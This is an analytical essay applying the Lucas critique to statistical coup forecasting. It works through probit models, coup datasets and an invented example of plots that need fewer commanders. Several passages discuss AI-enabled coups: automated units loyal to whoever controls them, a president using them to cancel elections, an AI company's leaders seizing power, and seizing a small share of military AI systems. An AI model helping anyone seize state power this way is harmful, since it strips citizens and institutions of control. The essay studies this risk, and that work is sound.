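# The Lucas critique applied to coup forecasting under AI

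## What the Lucas critique says and why it reaches coup forecasts

The Lucas critique is an argument about forecasting that the economist Robert Lucas published in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of a new tax or monetary policy. Lucas objected that the numbers in those equations summarised choices firms and households had made under the old policy. People choose differently under a new policy, which changes the numbers, so a forecast that holds them fixed can be badly wrong even if the equation fitted past data well.

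Coup forecasts use equations of the same kind. A coup attempt is an illegal, overt bid by people within the state to remove the sitting executive. Political scientists record whether one took place in each country in each year (a "country-year") and estimate how the risk varies with features such as income, the age of the regime or an economic crisis. The number that links a feature to the predicted risk is its coefficient. Each coefficient reflects past choices by officers about whether to join a plot, by soldiers about whether to obey, and by officials about whether to go along. If AI systems take over part of what those people do, the coefficient may no longer hold.

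Whether a pattern in past coups still holds under AI depends on which choices the pattern summarises and how AI changes them. Lucas's argument is useful for working this out, although he had taxes and monetary policy in mind, and a technology fits his framework less neatly than a tax does.

### The argument in Lucas's notation

The economists whom Lucas criticised worked with a model of the form

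$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\; x_t,\; \theta,\; \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ contains the outside forces that act on it, including policy, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The statistician estimates $\theta$, a list of fixed parameters that includes the coefficients, then compares two policies by running the same $F$ with the same $\theta$ on two different paths of $x$. The comparison is meaningful only if $\theta$ stays the same when the path of $x$ changes.

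Lucas saw no reason to expect that. $F$ and $\theta$ come from the decision rules of firms and households, and each rule is somebody's best response to the circumstances they expect. A firm cannot settle how much to invest without some view of future taxes. When a government changes the pattern of its policy it changes those views, and the decision rules change with them. Lucas therefore proposed a different form:

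$$x_t = G(y_t,\; \lambda,\; \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\; x_t,\; \theta(\lambda),\; \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the policy regime, meaning the rule by which policy responds to events (not the government in power), and $\eta_t$ is another random disturbance. The critique is that the parameters depend on the policy regime, which is written as $\theta(\lambda)$. A change in $\lambda$ alters both the values of $x$ and the parameters that turn $x$ into outcomes. A forecaster who keeps the old $\theta$ accounts only for the change in $x$.

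Lucas calculated how large the error can be in the case of an investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much investment such credits produce, using a method that treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas pointed out that a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary by design. If a credit is permanent, it also lowers the resale value of a machine bought today, because next year's buyers can get new machines at the subsidised price too. If the credit is about to lapse, the firm buys at the subsidised price and next year owns a machine worth the full price, so it has a strong reason to buy now.

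In Lucas's model, the jump in the capital that an industry wants when the credit comes on is proportional to

$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)$$

where $r$ is the yearly cost of capital, $\delta$ is the yearly rate of depreciation, $q$ is the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and $p$ is the chance that a credit now on will stay on. Lucas took $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$. A credit that almost never comes but then stays for good ($q = 0$, $p = 1$) gives 0.29. A credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one ($q = 0.2$, $p = 0$) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. For a credit that comes constantly and never lasts, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought that more realistic delays in investment would bring the 4.5 down somewhat. Still, the machines, the cost of capital and the size of the credit are identical in all these cases. Only $p$ and $q$ differ, and they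 are the $\lambda$ of this example.

A model can fit past data well and still be open to the critique, as Lucas's treatment of the Phillips curve (the observed tendency of output and employment to be high when inflation is high) shows. In his model, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising or only theirs, so a surprise burst of inflation leads them to produce more. As long as average inflation and its volatility stay roughly constant, an econometrician will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But a lasting rise in inflation would not raise output, because sellers would come to expect it.

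Lucas thought his argument mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. He noted that forecasters stayed accurate by re-estimating their equations often and adjusting the intercept (the constant term) whenever recent errors all ran in one direction. These adjustments can keep a forecast accurate for a few quarters while conditions change slowly, but that accuracy is not evidence about what follows a change in policy regime. By the same reasoning, the critique gives little reason to distrust a coup forecast for next year in a country whose security forces work as they always have. It gives more reason to distrust a forecast for a decade in which machines replace the palace guard.

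### Autonomy, the older idea

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. The central idea goes back at least to 1938, when the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the League of Nations about Jan Tinbergen's equations for the business cycle. Hendry and Morgan (1995) printed the memorandum as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch admired the equations but complained that Tinbergen more or less assumed that relations found by fitting curves to data were the relations of economic theory.

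A contributor to the discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* later said that, in Frisch's sense, a feature is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. The contributor credited Tjalling Koopmans with a related sense, in which a relation is autonomous if one can move it from one model to another. A forecaster who applies a coefficient from twentieth-century coups to an army run partly by software is attempting much the same thing.

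Frisch's former assistant Trygve Haavelmo (1944) defined autonomy in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. A relation is more autonomous if it would hold under a larger share of the structures that the economy might conceivably have. Haavelmo used the example of a car. Someone driving on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal, and can drive by that relation, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation "confluent" if it results from combining several others, and observed that it can never be more autonomous than the relations that went into it.

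One of his examples comes very close to Lucas's critique, three decades before Lucas made it. Suppose banks raise their interest rate whenever lending exceeds saving, and the excess lending also pushes up prices. As long as banks keep doing this, prices and interest rates move in the same direction, and a statistician could fit that relation to the data. In the underlying model, however, an interest rate above its normal level pushes prices down. A bank that used the fitted relation to predict the effect of a new interest policy would get the sign wrong.

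Haavelmo also explained why a statistician may not foresee that an equation will fail. He distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset it produced. A factor that hardly varied has almost no factual influence, however large its potential influence. Because the equation fits well without it, researchers drop it and lose the piece of theory that would have explained a later failure. For coups, the obvious candidate is the number of people a plot must win over. That number has surely varied between plots, but a plot that needed hardly anyone has not been a realistic option, and a regression on income and crises has no term for the number needed.

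### Reduced-form and structural models

A structural model specifies the actors' aims, information and constraints, and derives the observed outcomes from them. A reduced-form model, in the loose sense now common, is an equation fitted to observed associations without any model of the decisions that produced them. Heckman (2010) recalls in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that the term originally had a narrower sense: a structural model rewritten so that everything determined inside the system depended only on variables from outside it. Coup regressions are reduced-form in the loose sense because nobody derived them from a model of what officers want.

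Forecasts depend on invariance, meaning that a coefficient stays the same when a stated change happens elsewhere in the system. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) treats a causal relation as invariant to an outside variable if that variable is excluded from the relation itself, and as "policy invariant" if the variable is a policy. His later lecture notes, *Econometric Causality* (2023), define structural parameters as invariant to a class of interventions, not necessarily to all of them, whatever the functional form or method of estimation. A claim that a coup coefficient is invariant therefore needs to specify which changes it is invariant to. For example, the effect of an economic crisis on coup risk might stay the same after a rise in military pay but change once machines replace human guards.

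Structural models are not guaranteed to escape the critique either. Heckman concluded in 1999 that the empirical record of the structural approach was mixed at best, and that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. John Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, goes further and warns that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. This should be a bigger worry for models of coup plotters than for models of consumers and firms, because there is less data on coup plotters.

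Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas named among his forerunners, argued in 1953 for what Heckman calls "Marschak's Maxim", that analysts can answer many policy questions without a full structural model. They need only some combination of the model's parameters to be invariant, and that combination is often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters. So the forecaster should decide which question to answer before deciding how much has to stay constant.

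### A plot that needs three commanders

Suppose a plot can go ahead only if it wins over three unit commanders. Each joins, independently of the others, with probability 0.3 in an ordinary year and 0.5 in an economic crisis (these numbers are invented for illustration). The chance of getting all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%, in an ordinary year and 0.5³, or 12.5%, in a crisis, so a crisis multiplies the risk by about 4.6. A researcher with enough country-years from this world would find that ratio, and it would hold up in years left out of the estimation.

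Now suppose that, because of automation, a plot needs only one commander instead of three, but commanders' willingness to join hasn't changed.

| Commanders the plot must win over | Chance in an ordinary year | Chance in a crisis | A crisis multiplies the chance by | Crisis coefficient on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.6 | 1.53 |
| Two | 9% | 25% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| One | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.51 |
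| None available: every unit automated and bound to the incumbent | 0% | 0% | no effect | undefined |

The risk rises a great deal, while the crisis coefficient on the log scale falls to a third of its earlier value. That coefficient is the natural logarithm of the multiplier. Here it equals the number of commanders times ln(0.5/0.3), so it shrinks in proportion to the number of commanders. The result is different on other scales, so anyone who claims that automation makes crises "matter less" for coups has to say which scale they mean. On the log-odds scale, which logistic regression uses, the coefficient falls by roughly half, from 1.64 to 0.85. In percentage points, the effect of a crisis doubles, from about 10 points to 20.

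A forecaster who kept using the old equation would put the risk at 2.7% in ordinary years, when it was really 30%, and at 12.5% in crises, when it was really 50%. Lucas observed that economic forecasters tend to adjust the intercept after a run of errors, but that would correct only part of the problem here. If the forecaster raised the intercept until the ordinary-year figure was right but left the crisis coefficient unchanged on the log-odds scale, the forecast for a crisis year would be 69%, against a true 50%.

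In Haavelmo's terms, the 4.6 is a confluent relation. It combines how willing each commander is with how many of them the plot needs, so it fails when the number needed changes, even if each commander's willingness does not. The example also illustrates Marschak's point, because a forecaster can work out the new crisis coefficient on the log scale without knowing the 0.3 or the 0.5. Dividing the old coefficient by three gives 0.51 per commander, which still holds in the new world. A forecaster who knows only that plots need fewer commanders can predict that the multiplier will shrink, but forecasting the level of risk also requires the probability that a commander joins.

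In the bottom row of the table, every unit is automated and bound to the incumbent. Plotters then have no commander to win over, so the chance of this sort of plot is zero in good years and bad, and a crisis has no effect on it. Automation therefore raises the risk when it replaces the plotters' accomplices but lowers it when it replaces people they might have recruited. A variable that measured only how automated the army is would mix these two effects.

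### Three kinds of failure, and the one Lucas meant

AI could make a coup forecast wrong without changing any coefficient, by changing the values of the predictors. Suppose economic disruption raises the frequency of crises from one year in ten to three in ten. In the three-commander world, the average yearly risk then rises from about 3.7% to 5.6%. The old equation is still correct, and a forecaster who foresees the crises will get the right answer from it. The economists whom Lucas criticised already handled this problem by routinely putting forecast values of $x$ into their models. Errors are more likely if a predictor moves outside the range that the data cover, because nobody has checked the equation there.

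The Lucas critique is about changes in a model's coefficients. A country's income, regime age and crisis may be the same as before, but the coup risk attached to them is different because people respond to them differently. More data from before the change do not help, because they only make the estimates of the old coefficients more precise.

A forecast can also fail because actors or events appear that the data never recorded. Past coups offer no evidence of how an official who holds the access credentials for a country's automated units would behave, because that position did not exist. Another example is an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. If a sitting president carries one out, using automated forces to cancel elections and close the courts, it does not count as a coup attempt under the usual definition,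 because nobody has tried to remove the executive. A model that predicts coup attempts would miss it even with perfectly updated coefficients. Lucas's argument concerns known kinds of decision-maker whose rules change, so it does not cover these cases. He came closest in a remark about the American investment credit of 1962, a policy so new that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out what rule firms believed lay behind it.

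It is doubtful whether a new technology counts as a change of regime on a literal reading of Lucas's paper. His $\lambda$ governs policy and, he adds in passing, other "shocks". In a footnote, he treats technological change as a separate reason for parameters to drift, and suggests that a random walk (an accumulation of unpredictable steps) probably describes its effect on production well. Haavelmo defined structure more broadly to include technical restrictions as well as behaviour, so for him a new technology is a change of structure. Strictly speaking, the three-commander example is Haavelmo's case rather than Lucas's, because no commander in it changes their mind.

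The Lucas critique applies once the commanders take their new situation into account. Officers who know that machines loyal to the president now guard the palace will expect plots to fail, and may turn down an invitation to join one that they would once have accepted. An officer who knows that a plot needs nobody else may be bolder, or may be more cautious because nobody else would share the blame. Either way, the 0.3 and the 0.5 change. Officers' decision rules are best responses to their circumstances, so when technology changes those circumstances, the rules change too, just as they would after a change in tax. Automation can also be a policy in the ordinary sense. Rulers have long practised coup-proofing through measures such as rival armed units, loyalty appointments and higher pay, and a ruler who buys automated guards to depend on fewer officers is changing $\lambda$ on purpose.

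Lucas thought outsiders could hope to predict how people will respond to a new regime only when the change is public and well understood, so that forecaster and decision-maker share an understanding of it. When a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out slowly, and the parameters describing their behaviour change in ways no econometrician can predict. A published programme to automate border posts might meet Lucas's condition, but the arrangements that protect a nervous president probably would not, because secrecy about who or what guards the palace is part of the protection.

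## Writing down the coup model and what it predicts

The example with three commanders used invented numbers. Actual coup forecasts start from a table of country-years, usually going back to about 1950. One column marks coup attempts with a 1 or a 0, and almost all its entries are 0. The other columns hold the predictors. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) used 10,764 country-years in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, of which 839 (a little under 8%) had a coup of some kind. That share is high because they counted more kinds of event than most researchers do.

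### From country-years to a probability

A straight-line regression can return a probability below 0 or above 1, so researchers put the predictors through a curve. They begin with a weighted sum for country $c$ in year $t$:

$$I_{ct} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1,c,t-1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{k,c,t-1}$$

The $x$'s are predictors such as income and growth, and the $\beta$'s are their coefficients. A probit model turns the sum into a probability with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution:

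$$\Pr(Y_{ct} = 1) = \Phi(I_{ct})$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the 1 or 0 in the outcome column. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of −1.5 gives 6.7%, and a sum of −3 gives 0.13%. A logit model uses the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-I})$ instead. Its coefficients are on a different scale, but its probabilities are usually much the same. Both curves are nearly flat at the bottom, so a coefficient's effect in percentage points depends on the starting sum. Adding 0.2 raises the probability by 3 points from a sum of −1.5, but by only about a tenth of a point from a sum of −3.

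The researcher then looks for the coefficients that make the recorded history most probable. For a probit, that means maximising

$$\sum_{c,t} \left[\, Y_{ct} \ln \Phi(I_{ct}) + (1 - Y_{ct}) \ln \Phi(-I_{ct}) \,\right]$$

The fit is penalized heavily when the equation gives a country a 0.1% risk in a year when its army seized power. The few hundred country-years with a coup therefore have a lot of influence on the fitted equation, and missing data can remove many of them. When Baker and colleagues added income, regime age and other predictors, their sample shrank from 10,764 country-years to 5,076, of which 398 were coup-years.

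The subscript $t-1$ means that the predictors come from the year before. They are lagged because a coup can sharply reduce growth in its own year, and because a forecaster writing in January does not yet have that year's figures. Lagging the predictors does not make them causes. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that their predictors describe a country's earlier condition and do not identify what causes coups.

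A good fit to past data proves little, so forecasters score their models out of sample. They estimate the equation on data up to some year, forecast the next year, compare the forecast with what happened, then move forward a year and repeat. The share of correct yes/no calls is nearly useless as a score. If three of 161 countries have a coup attempt in a given year, someone who always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. Two checks are more informative: whether the countries that had coups ranked near the top in predicted risk, and whether the predicted probabilities add up to roughly the number of coups that occurred. A model can rank countries well and still misjudge the level of risk. The common ROC curve, which plots the share of real events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged, measures only the ranking.

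### The main models and their record

Quantitative studies of coups go back to the 1970s, but Baker and colleagues note that scholars often trace the modern literature to Londregan and Poole (1990), who built a political-economy framework to explain when coups occur. Belkin and Schofer (2003) focused on institutional and political causes. Powell (2012) used simultaneous equations to study coup attempts and their success together. Researchers have proposed hundreds of causes, and no specification has become standard. Gassebner and others (2016) responded with a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether a predictor still matters when the equation includes different control variables.

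Four predictors recur in coup models: income per head, economic growth, the age of the regime, and how democratic it is. Baker and colleagues find that higher values of all four go with fewer coup attempts, and the coefficients barely change when they add regional effects or replace the time trend with separate effects for each decade. Forecasters tend to add the leader's time in office, infant mortality and some measure of conflict.

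Most of this work set out to explain coups. Fewer studies forecast them for particular countries, and some of those predict a broader outcome. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast any removal of a leader that breaks a country's rules, whether by coup, revolt or assassination. Their monthly data on up to 168 countries include 45 such events between March 2001 and March 2014. They used split-population duration regression, which estimates whether a country is at risk at all separately from when the event will happen. Slow-moving features such as wealth and regime type help estimate whether a country is at risk, and signals such as rising protest help estimate the timing. They estimated seven such models on different themes and combined them.

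The forecasts for April to September 2014 put Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the countries at highest risk, and Thailand did have a successful coup that year. The news item *Predicting Regime Change* reports a similar success in 2021, when CoupCast flagged Chad and Mali. CoupCast, now at the University of Central Florida, estimates each national leader's monthly risk of being overthrown in a coup. These successes are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of accuracy without a full list of the warnings that no coup followed.

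Three years later, two of the same forecasters published a more detailed forecast, *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017), which estimates the risk of a successful and of a failed coup separately for 161 countries, then combines the two. Burundi ranked highest, at 12%. To test whether the method would have picked out Turkey, where a coup failed in July 2016, they also forecast 2016 using only earlier data. Turkey ranked 11th for a failed attempt and 26th for an attempt of either kind, so on the combined ranking it would have made a watchlist of 30 countries but not one of 20. Ward and Beger already knew about the Turkish coup when they ran this test, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand.

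They said themselves that their probabilities were less reliable than their ranking of countries. The probabilities for 2017 added up to about five attempts, which they thought was probably too many. Their models had learned mainly from decades with five to ten attempts a year, but the average since 2001 had been two to four. They also put the risk in the United States at about 2%, which ranked it 103rd, and explained that the figure reflected American infant mortality, which is high for a rich country. Infant mortality may well help to sort poor countries by coup risk, but it is hard to believe that it means the same thing for the American army.

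Newer work relies more on machine learning. CoupCast combines a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a set of regressions that its makers retrain each year. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that the two parts are about equally good alone and much more accurate together, but it gives no scores. It also reports that CoupCast had only about 600 coups to learn from. One Earth Future, the non-profit that ran the system from 2016 to 2021, handed it over partly because its executive director had come to doubt that the predictions could affect policy.

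*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, used machine learning to study how economic, political and security shocks combine with a country's long-standing weaknesses before a coup. The follow-up, *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), derived coup probabilities for all countries from this kind of model. The method is appealing because it can find interactions, such as a recession that affects coup risk only where the state is already weak. The Lucas critique still applies, because although a random forest has no single coefficient for growth, its fitted function summarises how people behaved in the years it was trained on.

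The most recent approach uses newspapers instead of national statistics. In *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text for Detecting and Predicting Disruptive Institutional Events*, Mayoral, Mueller and colleagues (2026) convert headlines into numerical vectors that capture their meaning. They then measure how similar each headline is to examples describing a coup, an irregular extension of a term limit or a weakening of the courts. They use these scores, with some human checking, to identify past events in more than 170 countries and forecast new ones up to twelve months ahead. Unlike yearly data, news text can reflect a crisis within weeks.

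The evidence that it forecasts well is still mostly verbal. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, a summary of the paper, presents ROC curves from a test that ran to October 2025 on a model trained on news up to 2014. These curves measure how well the method detects events that newspapers are already reporting. For the forecasts, the summary reports only that the model separates higher-risk from lower-risk months relatively well. Still, two of the project's three outcomes are actions an incumbent takes to stay in power, a feature the older projects lack.

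### What counts as a coup

A coup forecast covers only the events coded as coups in its data, and the main datasets differ in which events they include. The most widely used dataset comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). It defines a coup attempt in the usual way, as an illegal and overt attempt by state insiders to remove the executive. The insiders can be soldiers or civilian officials. It counts an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

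They merged 14 earlier datasets, which gave them 2,141 possible coups, and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They threw out about 800. In 167 cases they found no overt challenge, usually because the "coup" was a plot or a rumour, and governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Another 153 cases were insurgent fighting. They also removed 52 self-coups, in which the existing leader seized power, and 46 events that never threatened the chief executive's position. In South Vietnam in December 1964, for instance, military leaders dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians but made no move against the president.

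The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, defines coups more broadly. Its researchers count any organised effort to remove a national executive by irregular means, or to displace the authority of any top branch of government (*It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup*, 2022). Civilians who hold no office, including business owners, can attempt a "dissident coup", and a chief executive can attempt an "auto-coup". The Center also counts conspiracies that the authorities foil before anyone acts. Under these rules, it classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted dissident coup and an attempted auto-coup.

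Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 removals of leaders by coup between 1950 and 2024 in Powell and Thyne's data, about half the Center's count of successes, though over a slightly shorter period.

The table below applies three definitions to some events that AI might make easier. The third column uses an irregular change of leader, the outcome that Beger and colleagues forecast.

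| Event | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center | Irregular leadership change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence minister uses automated units to depose the president | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The same bid collapses within hours | Counts, as a failure | Counts, as an attempt | Does not count |
| AI surveillance exposes the plotters before they move | Does not count | Counts, as a conspiracy | Does not count |
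| The president uses automated units to close the courts and cancel elections | Does not count | Counts, as an auto-coup | Does not count |
| An AI company's leadership deposes the president without help from officials | Does not count | Counts, as a dissident coup | Counts |

Whether a seizure of power involving the company counts as a coup depends on who leads it. Powell and Thyne count the 1953 coup in Iran, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out with foreign support. By the same logic, a general's coup would still count if a company supplied the systems for it. If the company's own leaders seized power and no state insider took part, the event would not count.

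A model trained on Powell and Thyne's data therefore forecasts only some of the ways AI could help someone take power, and scoring it against the same data won't reveal the gap. If a president uses automated forces to take full control of a country to which the model gave a 0.1% risk, the data record a 0 for that year and the forecast scores well. Powell and Thyne had sound reasons for their rules, chiefly to avoid mixing coups with civil wars and popular uprisings, but a low probability under those rules doesn't mean a self-coup is unlikely.

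The wider definition includes these events but pools them with very different ones. A coefficient estimated on Cline data averages over mutinous officers, presidents who close parliaments, armed civilians and plotters whom the police arrested in time. If low income encourages the officers but has little effect on what presidents do, the pooled coefficient will be wrong for both. Beger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own data, noting that the causes of a classic military coup probably differ from those of a popular revolution.

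Estimating a separate equation for each type of coup would be better in principle, and newer datasets make it easier. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021), for example, introduced the Colpus data, which record who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their relationship to the regime. But every split leaves fewer events for estimating each equation. Powell and Thyne found only 52 self-coups to discard in the combined work of 14 research teams. Those teams weren't necessarily trying to list every self-coup, but 52 events are few for estimating half a dozen coefficients.

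Whether a dataset counts plots could matter a good deal if AI improves surveillance. Suppose officers conspire as often as before, but the security services catch more plots early. Powell and Thyne's count would fall, while the Cline Center's total might stay the same, with conspiracies replacing attempts. Forecasters using the two datasets would then disagree about whether coups were becoming rarer, even though both counts were correct.

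The historical record also keeps changing. The Cline Center's list grew from 975 events in December 2022 to 1,161 in February 2026, and conspiracies make up half of the increase. Its version history shows that 66 of the additions came from events that Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that larger updates would bring substantial revisions. A coefficient can therefore shift between editions of a dataset even if officers' behaviour stays the same, so a forecaster looking for real changes in behaviour needs to keep the edition fixed.

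### Two forecasts for 2020

Baker and colleagues published an equation for coup attempts that is simple enough to work by hand. It belongs to a larger game-theoretic model of the plotters, but for attempts alone it is an ordinary probit. In their preferred version, the sum is

$$I = 27.88 - 0.0139\,T - 1.425\,g - 0.179\,\ln y - 0.00623\,d - 0.0106\,p$$

where $T$ is the calendar year, $g$ is the growth rate of income per head, $y$ is income per head in dollars, $d$ is the number of years since the last change of regime, and $p$ is the country's Polity score, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy.

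The forecasts below illustrate the model by applying its published coefficients to two invented countries. Baker and colleagues did not make these forecasts. Country A is poor, with a log income of 7.5 (about $1,800 a head), no growth, a five-year-old regime and a Polity score of −3. Country B has a log income of 11 (about $60,000 a head), growth of 2%, a 150-year-old regime and a Polity score of 10.

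| Part of the sum | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and year: 27.88 − 0.0139 × 2020 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Growth | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Log income | −1.34 | −1.97 |
| Regime age | −0.03 | −0.93 |
| Polity score | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Total | −1.54 | −3.24 |
| Probability of a coup attempt in 2020 | about 6% | about 0.06% |

Country A's risk is about 1 in 16 and Country B's about 1 in 1,650. More than half of the gap between the two sums comes from regime age, and most of the rest from income. Growth has little effect in ordinary times. If income per head in Country A fell by 10%, its risk would rise from 6.2% to 8.1%. The same fall would nearly double Country B's risk, but only from 0.06% to 0.11%.

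These figures are imprecise because the published coefficients are rounded. The year coefficient, published as 0.0139, could be anything from 0.01385 to 0.01395, and the equation multiplies it by 2,020. That alone could move each sum by up to 0.1 in either direction. Country A's forecast could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 7.5%, and Country B's from 0.04% to 0.09%. A more precise forecast would require the unrounded coefficients.

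The statistical uncertainty is larger than the rounding error, at least for Country B. Baker and colleagues report a standard error of 0.00182 on the regime-age coefficient. This hardly matters for a five-year-old regime, but for Country B's 150-year-old regime, moving the coefficient to either end of its 95% confidence interval, with everything else held fixed, changes the forecast to 0.008% or 0.35%. This check is rough because the other coefficients would shift a little to compensate. The average regime in the data was 16 years old, so the estimated effect of another year of age comes mostly from much younger regimes. Country B's low risk depends on extending that estimate in a straight line for more than a century. If its regime were 50 years old and everything else were the same, its risk would be 0.45%, seven times higher.

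Estimates for such countries vary widely. Ward and Beger's figure of 2% for the United States is over thirty times the estimate for Country B, though the United States in 2017 was not far from Country B in income or regime age. Ward and Beger used Powell and Thyne's narrower list of coups, which should have made their figure lower. The data contain so few coups in rich, old democracies that the estimates depend largely on the choice of predictors and the shape of the curve. Several of the countries where companies are building the most advanced AI are rich, old democracies, so their baseline risk is uncertain by more than a factor of ten even before accounting for AI.

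The definition also affects Country A's 6%. Baker and colleagues fitted the equation to Cline Center data and report 463 country-years with a failed coup. The Center's list at the end of 2022, close to the edition they cite, had only 346 failed attempts, plus 188 conspiracies. So their failures apparently include plots that the authorities stopped in advance. The 6% is best read as the chance that Country A will have an event the Center would list, which could be a foiled conspiracy or a power grab by its own president. The chance of an attempt in Powell and Thyne's sense should be lower, and the 6% isn't directly comparable with a forecast from Ward and Beger.

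The year term needs the most care in any forecast about AI. The equation includes it because coup attempts became rarer between 1950 and 2021 by more than income, growth, regime age and democracy can account for. For a country with Country A's characteristics, the equation gives a risk of 16% in 1980 and 6% in 2020. If only the year changes, the risk in 2035 is 4% for Country A and 0.03% for Country B. The fall after 2020 comes entirely from the assumption that whatever made coups rarer in the past will continue to do so at the same pace. Ward and Beger suggested, without claiming to know, that the spread of the internet and social media might be part of the explanation, because governments can generally control communications and so make it harder for plotters to create the impression that they have already won. A forecaster who uses the equation for the 2030s is relying on a trend with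 no agreed cause, in a period when AI may change the causes.

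## Tracing each predictor to the people whose choices produce it

The proposed explanations for most predictors in coup models, apart from the year term, involve choices by officers, soldiers or rulers. Those choices differ between predictors, so automation would not affect every coefficient in the same way.

### How officers choose a side

Many predictors matter partly because of what officers do once a coup has begun. Singh (2014), in *Seizing power*, explains coup outcomes as a coordination problem. Officers want to avoid both a civil war and ending up on the losing side, so each backs the side they expect the others to back. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to his Naval War College staff profile, *Naunihal Singh*. In a review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) adds that most of the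 Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision.

On this account, a weak force can win by looking strong. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army has already joined them, and if nobody contradicts them, even officers who dislike the coup go along with it. In Moscow in 1991, by contrast, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters had no backing. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

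Orbach accepts the theory in general but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology. Singh's data begin in 1950, and seven of the eight cases he studied in depth are Ghanaian. In Germany in July 1944, the plotters and their opponents both assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, so the plot collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Japan in February 1936, some senior generals sympathised with the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Both cases fit the coordination theory if it allows for shared beliefs about who has the right to command, because those beliefs affect what each officer expects the others to do.

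An automated unit follows whoever its designers gave authority over it, or whoever has broken into its controls. It does not change sides because a broadcast claims that everyone else has. Bluffing would therefore work less well against an automated army, but real control of a small part of it might be enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with 10% of a country's military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis.

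Automation could also change which officers are able to attempt a coup. Singh compares coups led by senior officers, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers, and finds that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank, because generals have the connections to make victory look certain. A captain can still lead out the company he commands in person, but he would have nobody to lead if machines replaced the company and were controlled only from headquarters. Coups from below would probably become rarer, while a general at headquarters might need fewer people to carry one out.

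### Regime age and recent coups

Coup risk tends to fall as a regime gets older. One explanation, which follows from Singh's theory, is that the longer officers have seen their colleagues defend a regime, the more confidently they expect them to do it again. Another is that rulers learn how to prevent coups. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, including three in 1949. Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. By trial and error, he had built a system for preventing the kind of coup that had brought him to power.

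The evidence that rulers become safer with time is mixed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of coups and gives rulers time, but that the general risk stays high even for long-serving rulers. This finding covers individual rulers in one region, so it need not contradict Baker and colleagues' worldwide estimate for regimes. But it suggests that the regime-age coefficient may partly reflect which regimes survive.

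A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose half of all new regimes are fragile, with a 10% chance of falling to a coup each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. These chances never change, and only coups end regimes. The average risk among new regimes is 5.5%. After 20 years, 12% of the fragile regimes and 82% of the sturdy ones are left, so the average risk among the survivors is 2.2%. Older regimes therefore look much safer, even though no individual regime's risk has fallen.

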